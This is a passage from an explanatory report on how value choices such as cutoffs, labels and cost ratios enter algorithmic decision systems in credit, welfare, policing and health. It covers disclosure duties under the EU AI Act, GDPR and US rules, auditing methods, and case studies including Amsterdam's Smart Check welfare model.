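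The company that supplies the credit score should report how often the score is wrong, and for whom. The company has no particular claim to decide how much harm a wrong refusal does, which applicants can describe better than anyone. But applicants don't all want the same cutoff. Raising the maximum accepted risk of default to 25% would help people with a 20% risk, while safer borrowers might pay higher interest to cover the losses.

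### A welfare office

A person who needs welfare can't apply to a different state. The office also spends public money and can send investigators to people's homes, so all four premises of the argument for public authority apply fully. The provider has the weakest claim to make these choices. Narayanan points out that developers have no proper authority to set a public body's goals, even when officials are happy to let them.

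Public authority can be exercised without a rigid rule from the legislature. Suppose an office has money for 500 hardship grants and serves two districts with 1,000 families each. In the poorer district 400 families are in hardship, and in the richer one 100 are. If the office can identify all of them, it can give each a grant. A law requiring equal selection rates would give each district 250 grants, so 150 families in hardship would get nothing and 150 families not in hardship would get a grant. Lagioia and colleagues use a similar case to argue that applying parity rules without regard to context can widen the differences they are meant to reduce. An official who knows the purpose of the grants needs some discretion, and should have to explain how she uses it.

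The budget is also open to question. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo, who showed that under certain conditions an office does more good by helping more people than by spending the money on better predictions. An elected council can make that decision, but an official in charge of the software can't.

For fraud checks, the council could ask whether to rank people at all. Bambauer and Zarsky recommend considering this first, because a lottery sometimes works nearly as well as a prediction and treats everyone alike. If Rotterdam had picked welfare recipients at random, each would have had about a 3% chance of being investigated in a given year. Its model may have found more violations, but the investigations fell mainly on people who resembled past suspects.

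Claimants should have a say here too, since they know which forms confuse honest people and what a home visit is like. The council would then have to decide whether finding about 100 more violations a year was worth concentrating the visits on the same kinds of people. Its members could debate that without knowing how the model's 500 decision trees worked.

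## What must be disclosed, and to whom

Council members can debate whether 100 more violations justify the home visits only if someone gives them the figures. A claimant who wants to know why an investigator came to her door also needs information, but different facts from those a councillor needs to decide next year's policy. Most disclosure laws provide useful information to one kind of reader and little to the others.

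### Five readers with different needs

Suppose the lender with the 10% cutoff bought its model from a scoring company. A regulator can order either company to make changes, but first needs to know which choices they made and why. The lender, as deployer, can't set a sensible cutoff without knowing what the score predicts and how well. An auditor needs records of individual cases to recalculate the error rates rather than rely on the company's figures. A refused applicant wants to know why the lender turned her down and what would have changed the result. The public, which in practice mostly means journalists, researchers and campaigners, needs totals that reveal patterns no single applicant could see.

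Information that helps one reader may be useless to another. An applicant can do little with a description of the training data, and a journalist can't tell from the explanation given to one applicant that the lender refuses good payers in one group twice as often as in another.

### The file for EU regulators

The EU AI Act's fullest disclosure duty requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a technical file before selling the system. The contents listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV* cover most of the places where value judgements enter. The provider must record its key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system "is designed to optimise for", and how the developers obtained, selected and labelled the training data. It must also record any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, give the system's accuracy for particular groups, and justify its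 performance measures.

The file must include test logs and all test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. These records could expose what Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, calls "fairness hacking", where a company picks whichever measure makes its model look fair. If the developers tried eight measures and reported one, the logs should contain the other seven.

The list still has gaps. It doesn't mention cutoffs by name. A cutoff built into the product probably falls under "main classification choices", but if the deployer sets the cutoff, the provider has nothing to record. The provider must report accuracy by group, but not the largest difference in accuracy between groups that it was prepared to accept. It must also describe how it labelled the data, but a maker of hospital software could meet that requirement by explaining how it added up medical bills. Only the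 broader duty to give reasons for key choices would require the maker to explain why it used bills as a measure of illness.

A provider can also comply while hiding which errors its system makes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that nothing in the Act clearly requires a provider that reports a combined measure to report its components separately. Suppose 100 people in a test have melanoma. One model finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 67 healthy people, while another finds 57 and wrongly flags six. Both have an F1 score of 0.70, which is an average of precision (the share of flagged people who have melanoma) and the share of cases found. From this score alone, the regulator could not tell whether the provider had chosen to miss ten cancers or 43. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to report the measures separately and to write down the value judgements behind them.

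Few people will read these files. Most providers assess their own compliance, and among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. Otherwise the file stays with the provider unless an authority asks for it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that equality bodies and other rights authorities can obtain documentation through the regulator when they need it for their work, but the applicant has no right to see it.

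### What deployers and affected people learn

The deployer receives a shorter document. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. They need to cover results for particular groups or the training data only "when appropriate". Where applicable, they must also include information for interpreting the output, which should at least cover the boundaries of risk bands like those in COMPAS. They don't have to explain what the system optimises for, or why. A lender choosing a cutoff may therefore have access to less information about the model than a regulator, who will probably never read the file. The 2026 amendments allow deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, so a lender could measure some of the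 missing results itself.

Some deployers must report to the regulator in turn. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants doesn't have to write an assessment. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. It doesn't have to mention a cutoff, so a welfare office could describe the harm of investigating honest claimants without stating how many such investigations it accepts for each violation it finds.

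The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* sets out the affected person's own right. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A lender could tell an applicant that the score counted heavily and that her debts lowered it. Whether "main elements" includes the cutoff is open to argument, and the wording doesn't cover error rates for other people. The right doesn't extend to systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient can't rely on it if diagnostic software misses her melanoma.

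### When the duties apply

The 2026 amendments postponed most of these duties. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the main reason was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they need to show compliance.

| Duty | Recipient | Listed uses, such as credit, hiring and policing | Regulated products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
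| Technical file (Annex IV) | Regulator | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Regulator | 2 December 2027 | Not required |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Affected person | 2 August 2026 | No right |

The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant refused credit could plausibly argue that the Act already lists credit scoring, so she has this right now. The lender could plausibly answer that no system is legally high-risk yet.

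The amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline only if their design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, the explanatory part of the amending regulation, selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. A provider that first sells a scoring system in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2031 without the file, as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear whether moving a cutoff counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so that deadline applies to a welfare office's old model but not to a private lender's.

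### What a credit scorer must explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing, and it gives Europeans a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) have made that right more useful for credit scores.

The first, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score, and it gave only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank decided. If the court had accepted this, the applicant could have learned little from either company, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision and the bank wouldn't have known how the score worked. The court noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost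 all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). It held that producing the score is an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. The court didn't specify how strongly, so a bank that combines the score with several other checks may be able to argue that the rule doesn't cover it.

The second ruling came in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. She asked for an explanation, and the dispute reached the CJEU.

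The court held that she could require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that a company could instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs her interests against the company's (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

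Neither ruling clearly entitles anyone to know the cutoff. Suppose an applicant scores 640 and the phone company's cutoff is 650. The agency could explain exactly how it calculated 640, and she still wouldn't know why that wasn't enough. From an answer such as "with one fewer late payment you would have got the contract", she could infer roughly where the cutoff is, but not how the company weighs a wrongful refusal against an unpaid bill, or whether people like her are refused more often.

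### British, American and Colorado rules

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting people. The template has fields for the tool's purpose, the alternatives officials considered, the data, the model's performance and people's role in the final decision. It has no separate field for a cutoff or a tolerated gap. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that the standard would be compulsory for departments. Publication is voluntary for local police forces and councils.

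American rules on clinical tools require disclosure to doctors and hospitals. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified health-record software have had to give users access to 31 facts, called "source attributes", about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's output, which patients the training data covered, whether race was an input, what the developers did to make the tool fair, and how it performed in tests. The software makers have to disclose less about tools that a hospital buys elsewhere.

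This list would have helped hospitals choosing patients for extra care. A doctor who read that a tool's output was "predicted medical spending" could have asked why the hospital was using it to find sick people. But the list doesn't include the cutoff for an alert, or the relative harm of missing a patient and raising a needless alert. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed removing the source-attribute requirement to reduce the burden on software companies, so hospitals may lose the information they have now.

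As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI law, which is separate from the state's insurance rules, required developers to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's purpose and limitations, and how they had tested it for discrimination. A deployer that used AI in an adverse decision, such as one about a job or a loan, had to tell the person the principal reasons, how the system contributed, and what kind of data it used. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, and the state's attorney general could demand the documents. None of these duties mentioned cutoffs or cost ratios. Lawmakers later moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, partly to give themselves another session to revise the law, so the original text may not match what companies must disclose in December 2026.

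### Who learns which choice

The table compares what each regime requires, including regimes that do not apply yet. "Partly" means the duty covers only some cases or only some of the information. "Results" means the reader learns of differences between groups but not which differences the organisation tolerates. Model cards, in the last row, are voluntary documentation.

| Regime | Reader | Cutoff | Label | Data choices | Objective | Tolerance |
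|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, technical file | Regulator; auditor for some systems | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Results |
| AI Act, instructions | Deployer | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Some results |
| AI Act, impact assessment | Regulator | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, explanation | Affected person | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No |
| GDPR after the rulings | Affected person | Unclear | Partly | Own data | No | No |
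| UK transparency record | Public | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| US clinical rule | Deployer | No | Yes | Yes | No | Some results |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | Deployer | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| New York hiring audits | Auditor and public | No | No | No | No | Results |
| Model card | Public | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Results |

No regime in the table requires an organisation to disclose how large a gap it accepts or to state a cost ratio. A reader who knows the cutoff can work out the ratio if the scores are calibrated, but only the voluntary regime has a plain "yes" for disclosing the cutoff. The people affected by the errors are told the least.

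### New York's missing audits

The best evidence on whether companies publish what they must comes from New York City's hiring law. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit results and notices to applicants that the law requires. They found audit results from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13.

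The other 373 may not have broken the law. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that finds no audit on a rival's site can't tell whether the rival uses no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Requiring employers either to state publicly that they use no covered tool or to explain why theirs is exempt would remove much of the doubt.

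Enforcement was weak as well. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, reported that the city department in charge had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of their test calls went to the wrong place.

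The lack of complaints is unsurprising, because an applicant who never saw a notice doesn't know that software scored her and so doesn't know to complain. A law that relies on complaints needs somebody to check the notices first.

### Model cards and the missing cost ratio

Developers also disclose information voluntarily. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a short document to accompany each published model, describing its intended uses, training and test data, and performance for different groups. It also proposes that developers state any decision threshold and explain why they chose it, which few laws require.

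"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photos, that shows how little an explanation of a cutoff can reveal. The card reports all results at a cutoff of 0.5 and notes that the different error rates there fall within a similar range, from 4% to 14%. This gives some reason for the cutoff, but similar error rates are desirable only if the errors do similar harm. The card doesn't discuss whether they do, an omission that hardly matters when detecting smiles but would matter when detecting tumours.

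Published cards often leave out much more. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About three-quarters had a section on training, but only about 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. The researchers didn't count cutoffs or cost ratios, but a card that reports no evaluation is unlikely to justify a cutoff, so cards that state a cost ratio are probably very rare. Many of these models also have no single use. The publisher of a general language model can't know how much harm a false positive will do, so the card that matters is the one written later by whoever turns the model into a hiring tool or a comment filter.

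### Ethical disclosure by default

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) propose building such disclosure into technical standards. In *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, they consider how standards bodies could handle words such as "fairness".

A standards body could settle the hard questions itself, for instance by setting the largest permitted gap, but its committees consist mainly of technical experts, often from industry, who have no democratic mandate to do so. It could instead record an existing consensus, as one major body has usually done. Where people disagree, though, there is no consensus to record, so the standard would stay vague. Each developer would then decide privately what fairness meant, and its certificate of compliance would give buyers a false sense of safety.

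Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt prefer standards that specify a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports and leave the value judgement to people closer to the system's use. For example, a provider of face-matching software would have to publish error rates for each group at several cutoffs, and a police authority could then choose a cutoff in public. This approach fits Lindblom's view that officials discover their values by comparing specific options. It also prevents the provider from picking the one measure that makes its product look good.

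The proposal works best where the local decision-maker is accountable to the people affected, and a private lender isn't. Standards under the AI Act are also voluntary, so a provider can try to prove compliance another way. Public reporting would therefore be more secure as a legal duty than as a clause in a standard.

### Secrecy, gaming and unread documents

Companies object that disclosure would give away trade secrets, and sometimes it would. The exact formula of a credit score took years to develop, and even a cutoff has commercial value, since a rival that knew a lender refused everyone above 10% could advertise to people at 11%. But a competitor would gain much less from knowing what a model predicts, how often it wrongly refuses people, and how its error rates differ between groups. For formulas and cutoffs, the CJEU's procedure offers a compromise, because a court can examine them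 without publishing them. The objection is weakest for a public body, which has no competitors, though its provider may have some.

Gaming is a more serious worry in some settings. Someone who learns that a bank checks every transfer above £5,000 can send £4,900. A cutoff on a score is harder to exploit, because people would also need to know which inputs affect the score and be able to fake them. Mortgage applicants in the United States knew about the 620 rule for years, and a dependable way to reach it was to pay their debts on time, which is what lenders want. Fraud teams have a better case for keeping their cutoffs and inputs secret than lenders do, or than the Home Office had with its police face-matching cutoff. But a fraudster gains nothing from learning that a bank treats a missed fraud as five times as bad as a false alarm, or that it holds up legitimate transfers from one group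 twice as often.

Disclosure can work even if only a few experts read the documents, as it did when ProPublica's reporters analysed COMPAS scores. Most applicants probably won't read them, and a long technical file would not help those who did. Writing the document may also change the decision, because a manager who must sign a reason for a cutoff has to find one first. This effect is hard to measure, and New York's experience suggests that it won't happen if companies can choose to publish nothing.

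A useful public statement could be short. The lender in the running example might give its 10% cutoff and the nine-to-one cost ratio behind it, and say that the ratio includes only its own losses. It could add its estimate of how many good payers it refuses in each group, the gap that would make it investigate, and the name of the committee that approved these figures. It would also need to explain the estimate, because of the selective labels problem.

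## How auditors and affected people can find and contest the choices

A statement like the lender's is of little use unless someone else can check its figures, and most organisations publish no such statement. Auditors can still work out what a system's settings do and what other settings would have done. They learn more when they can use the training data and code as well as the scores and outcomes.

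An invented welfare office illustrates the methods. Its model scores each recipient from 0 to 100, and the office investigates everyone who scores at least 40. To test the model, it also investigates 2,000 recipients picked at random, whatever their scores. Half of these 2,000 were born abroad.

### Sweeping the cutoff

The simplest test requires a list of each person's score, group and investigation result. The auditor picks a cutoff, counts the violations it would have uncovered and the needless investigations it would have caused in each group, and repeats the count at other cutoffs.

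| Cutoff | Violations found, born in the country | Needless investigations, born in the country | Violations found, born abroad | Needless investigations, born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 of 87 (34%) | 20 of 913 (2%) | 40 of 79 (51%) | 60 of 921 (7%) |
| 40 | 50 of 87 (57%) | 100 of 913 (11%) | 60 of 79 (76%) | 240 of 921 (26%) |
| 20 | 75 of 87 (86%) | 325 of 913 (36%) | 75 of 79 (95%) | 525 of 921 (57%) |

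At the office's cutoff of 40, someone who has broken no rule is more than twice as likely to face an investigation if they were born abroad. The auditor found this without seeing the model's formula, but she needed the random checks. Without them, she could not have tested any cutoff below 40 because of the selective labels problem.

Auditors can test a system without seeing personal data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes tests that the journalists designed and the city ran on its own records. The city sent back only the counts of correct and incorrect results, for eight ways of dividing applicants into groups. This protected people's privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

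### Retraining on another label

To test the choice of label, which a cutoff sweep leaves fixed, the auditor needs the training data and a second recorded outcome for the same people. Suppose the welfare office's model predicts any overpayment, including honest mistakes, and the files also record which cases officials judged to be deliberate fraud. The auditor can then train a second model that differs only in its label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with hospital records.

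Both models have to flag the same number of people, or the effect of the cutoff could be mistaken for the effect of the label. At a cutoff of 40, the office's model flags 450 of the 2,000 people, 67% of whom were born abroad. If that share fell to 58% with the second model, the choice of label would account for nine percentage points. Because officials also decided which cases counted as fraud, the auditor would still need evidence from outside the office to decide which label was better, as with Allegheny County's foster-care label.

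### Multiverse analysis

Developers make many other choices that nobody would think to test one at a time. Psychologists devised multiverse analysis for a similar problem, after finding that many published results depended on how researchers prepared their data. The analyst lists every choice and its reasonable alternatives, runs the analysis under every combination, and checks how much the results vary.

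Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied this to models that predict whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. They varied nine design choices, such as whether the model could use race, whether to group ages into bands, which type of model to train and where to put the cutoff. Each choice had two to five options, which gave 61,440 combinations. For each combination, they measured the largest gap between any two racial groups in either true positive or false positive rates, on a scale from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap).

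The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They were only weakly related to how well the models predicted (the correlation with one common measure of performance was 0.15), so a developer could often have had a smaller gap with little loss in performance.

How the developers divided the records between training and testing looks like a purely clerical choice, but it mattered most, accounting for 37.5% of the variation in the gap. The cutoff accounted for 8% by itself and a further 31% in combination with that division. Acting on the lowest-scoring tenth of people gave the largest gaps with one way of dividing the records, but the smallest average gaps with the others. An auditor who changed one setting at a time would have missed that the cutoff's effect depended on the division.

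The researchers then tested each model in 28 ways without changing the model itself. For example, they might combine all the minority groups into one or test only people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.64 in the original test and a perfect 0 in another. A company could therefore make almost any of these models look fair without falsifying any numbers, which is a version of the fairness hacking that Meding describes.

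These figures probably exaggerate the problem for an ordinary system. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and in a group that small, one or two people can change the error rate from 0% to 100%. Someone also has to decide which alternatives are reasonable. Simson and colleagues included dropping small racial groups from the data as one alternative because developers do this, though they strongly advise against it.

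Multiverse analysis needs the training data, the code and a lot of computing time, so a provider or a regulator could do it but a rejected applicant couldn't. Sampling can reduce the computing time. Testing a random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, identified the most important choices almost as well as testing the full set.

### Inferring the cost ratio from past decisions

An auditor can also work out how an organisation weighs the two kinds of error, even if it has never said. The method reverses the formula that turns a cost ratio into a cutoff. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, describe how a team at Facebook used it to examine the company's own systems. If *h* is the share of cases at the cutoff that prove correct,

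implied cost ratio = (1 − h) / h

In the welfare office's random checks, 100 people born in the country scored between 40 and 59, and 20 of them had broken the rules. Of the 200 people born abroad who scored in that range, 20 had. If violations are equally common throughout the range, investigating people just above the cutoff finds a violation 20% of the time in the first group and 10% in the second. The implied ratio of needless investigations to violations found is 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, for people born in the country and 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, for people born abroad. The sweep gives the same ratios, since lowering the cutoff from 60 to 40 uncovers 20 more violations in each group but adds 80 needless investigations in the first and 180 in the second.

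The office therefore investigates people born abroad on half as much evidence, as if missing a violation were nine times as bad as a needless investigation for them and four times as bad for the other group. Perhaps nobody at the office holds that view. The model may overstate the risk for people born abroad, in which case the office should correct the scores. Bakalar and colleagues treat such a difference as a reason to look for the cause.

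The auditor has to look at cases near the cutoff because average success rates can mislead. Suppose violations were equally common just above the cutoff in both groups, but one group also included many flagrant cases with very high scores. Investigators would find violations more often in that group overall, even though the office applied the same standard to everyone.

Few cases fall exactly on a cutoff, so the auditor has to use cases from a band of scores around it. Where low scores are more common than high ones, most of these cases will lie below the cutoff, and the band's average will understate the risk at the cutoff. Facebook's team therefore fitted a straight line through the band, giving the most weight to cases nearest the cutoff, and estimated the risk from the line's value there.

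The team adapted the method to human moderators, who don't give scores. It assumes that each post makes a stronger or weaker impression, that harmful posts make a stronger one on average, and that a moderator removes any post above a personal line. Comparing the moderators' decisions with an expert's shows roughly where that line is. Suppose that, for each of two groups of users, moderators wrongly remove 16% of harmless posts and miss 16% of harmful ones. Because these two error rates are equal, a post exactly on the line is as likely to be harmful as a random post from the same group. If 20% of the first group's posts are harmful and 10% of the second's, the implied ratios are again 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. The moderators are therefore stricter with the second group, even though the error rates are the same for both.

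All this depends on several assumptions:

- The organisation was free to move the cutoff. If the welfare office stopped at 40 because it had run out of investigators, the ratio partly reflects its budget.
- The recorded outcomes are equally accurate for both groups. If investigators search the finances of people born abroad more thoroughly, they will find more violations per person, and the true ratio for that group is even higher than 9.
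- Errors of the same kind are equally harmful within a group, and no other costs matter.
- There are enough cases near the cutoff. With only 20 violations behind each figure, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 7 for the first group and from 5.7 to 15 for the second.

Equal ratios aren't always right, since the same error can harm one group more than another. Bakalar and colleagues want the people responsible for products and policies to decide openly when the ratios should differ, and engineers to check whether the system carries out that decision. At Facebook, though, this means one part of the company decides and another checks.

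### Officials who chose the ratio first

Some public bodies have set the ratio before building the model. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, describes a tool that Philadelphia's probation department developed with Geoffrey Barnes and Jordan Hyatt of the University of Pennsylvania. The tool sorts people starting probation into low, moderate and high risk. The high-risk group are those considered likely to commit murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, rape or arson within two years, and the department supervises them more closely.

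Officials decided that failing to spot such a person was 2.6 times as bad as closely supervising someone who didn't need it. With a single cutoff on a calibrated probability, that ratio would mean closely supervising anyone whose risk was above 28%. Barnes insisted that the statisticians shouldn't choose the ratio, because an agency's leadership "has to live with the consequences of any error".

The decision also affects people on probation and victims of crime, but the article mentions only officials and researchers taking part. The officials had spent weeks studying caseloads and staffing before deciding that about 15% of people on probation should count as high risk. For any given model, setting that share largely determines the ratio, so 2.6 probably reflects the number of probation officers as much as anyone's view of the harm. Still, the department wrote down a number that a journalist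 or councillor could dispute, which few organisations do.

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, also decided which errors to avoid when it developed HART, a tool that forecasts whether a suspect in custody will reoffend within two years. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, said the worst error would be forecasting low risk for someone who turned out to be high risk. According to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, the developers consulted the police and built a system that was 98% accurate at avoiding that error. Its overall accuracy was about 63%.

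A later comparison covered people taken into custody in 2016 and 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. The gap was wider for low-risk forecasts, where HART was right 78.8% of the time and officers 66.5%. The force had asked for a tool that was cautious about rating people low risk and roughly got one, which the overall accuracy figures alone would not have shown. Suspects had no part in that choice, although they bore the consequences of the tool's caution. The force used the forecasts to help decide who could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution.

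### Rewriting the American kidney list

The reform of the US kidney waiting list involved a much wider group. A national network decides who is offered kidneys from deceased donors, and in the 2000s its kidney committee set out to replace rules based largely on waiting time. One early plan would have ranked patients mainly by how many extra years of life a transplant was likely to give them. At public meetings and in written comments, patients and doctors objected that this would push older people down the list. The committee later proposed matching most kidneys to patients close in age to the donor, but dropped the idea after federal officials warned that it might break age discrimination law.

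The rules that took effect in December 2014 are a compromise. The fifth of patients whom doctors expect to live longest after a transplant get priority for the best fifth of kidneys, and waiting time counts for much more in allocating the rest. The network also began counting waiting time from the start of dialysis for patients who joined the list after that. This particularly helped Black patients, who had often joined late.

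Here participants led the network to abandon its original objective of adding as many years of life as possible. The committee helped by publishing its drafts, along with simulations of who would gain and lose under each. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022), which recounts the process, shows that it took a lot of work over about ten years. Transplant professionals were far better represented than patients, and the network's board made the final decision.

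### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, gave it 15 facts about each applicant, and used a type of model whose workings people can follow. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Unlike most organisations, the city chose a fairness measure and explained why. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model.

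| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But among people who needed no investigation, they were 70% more likely. The figures differ because the city divided by everyone in a group, including people the model was right to flag. According to the records, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. Even if the city had closed the gap on its own measure completely, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have run about a 30% higher risk than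 a blameless Dutch one. The last row points the other way, since a flag was more often right for non-Dutch applicants. (The records depended partly on officials' opinions, as the city admitted, so none of these figures is exact.)

The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. It did the opposite among cases that hadn't deserved it. This nearly closed the nationality gap on the city's measure, but it widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong, and the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't examined.

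Meanwhile, the city had consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. Officials presented the model in late 2021 and held two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council called the model "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to using age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead.

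In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model sent more people to investigators but was not clearly better than caseworkers at choosing them.

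The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is more persuasive on performance because it rests on published counts. The two accounts differ less on bias than they seem to, because some of the reversal could be chance in a pilot of this size, and the project's manager said only that the city could not rule out discrimination. He wanted another 12 months of testing.

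The cutoff of 0.56 was part of the problem. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cutoff was too low for real applications. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the new bias.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

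Citizen participation seems to have mattered less than the "crucial role" Openresearch.amsterdam credits it with. The Participation Council changed the model's inputs, but its main advice was to stop, and the city followed it only 20 months later, after the pilot had gone badly. Nothing suggests that the council chose the fairness measure or the cutoff. Elected councillors had even less influence at first, since they learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. The recipients' objections may well have made it easier for Groot Wassink to stop, but he was free to ignore them, as officials had in 2022.

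In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and it doesn't mention Smart Check. The city promised a new arrangement and said it would consult organisations representing recipients in the meantime.

Stopping the model didn't end the bias, because caseworkers resumed the screening and the city's analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the cost of living and the burden of paperwork instead, which changing the model's settings could not have done.

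The public record is still misleading. *Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, omits the cutoff and the fairness measure. The entry was updated in September 2025, two years after the pilot, and lists the model as out of use, but it still presents the model as more equal and more effective than the caseworkers.

### Showing people the options before they choose

Amsterdam asked recipients for their views on a model after it had largely designed it. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing everyone involved what each rule would achieve before anyone chooses one. The method quantifies what the decision-maker gains, what the people subject to the decision gain or lose, and how a regulator would judge the distribution between groups. It then discards any rule that another rule beats on both performance and fairness,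 and people choose among the rest.

In an example using German credit data, how much gain a lender gives up for fairness depends heavily on how fairness is defined. A lender that sets a separate cutoff for each group can keep about 98% of its maximum gain if it aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. It keeps less than 75% if it aims to eliminate the difference between groups. Deciding some cases by lottery gives a better balance between the lender's gain and equality than any fixed cutoff. People who committed to equality before seeing these figures might choose differently after seeing them.

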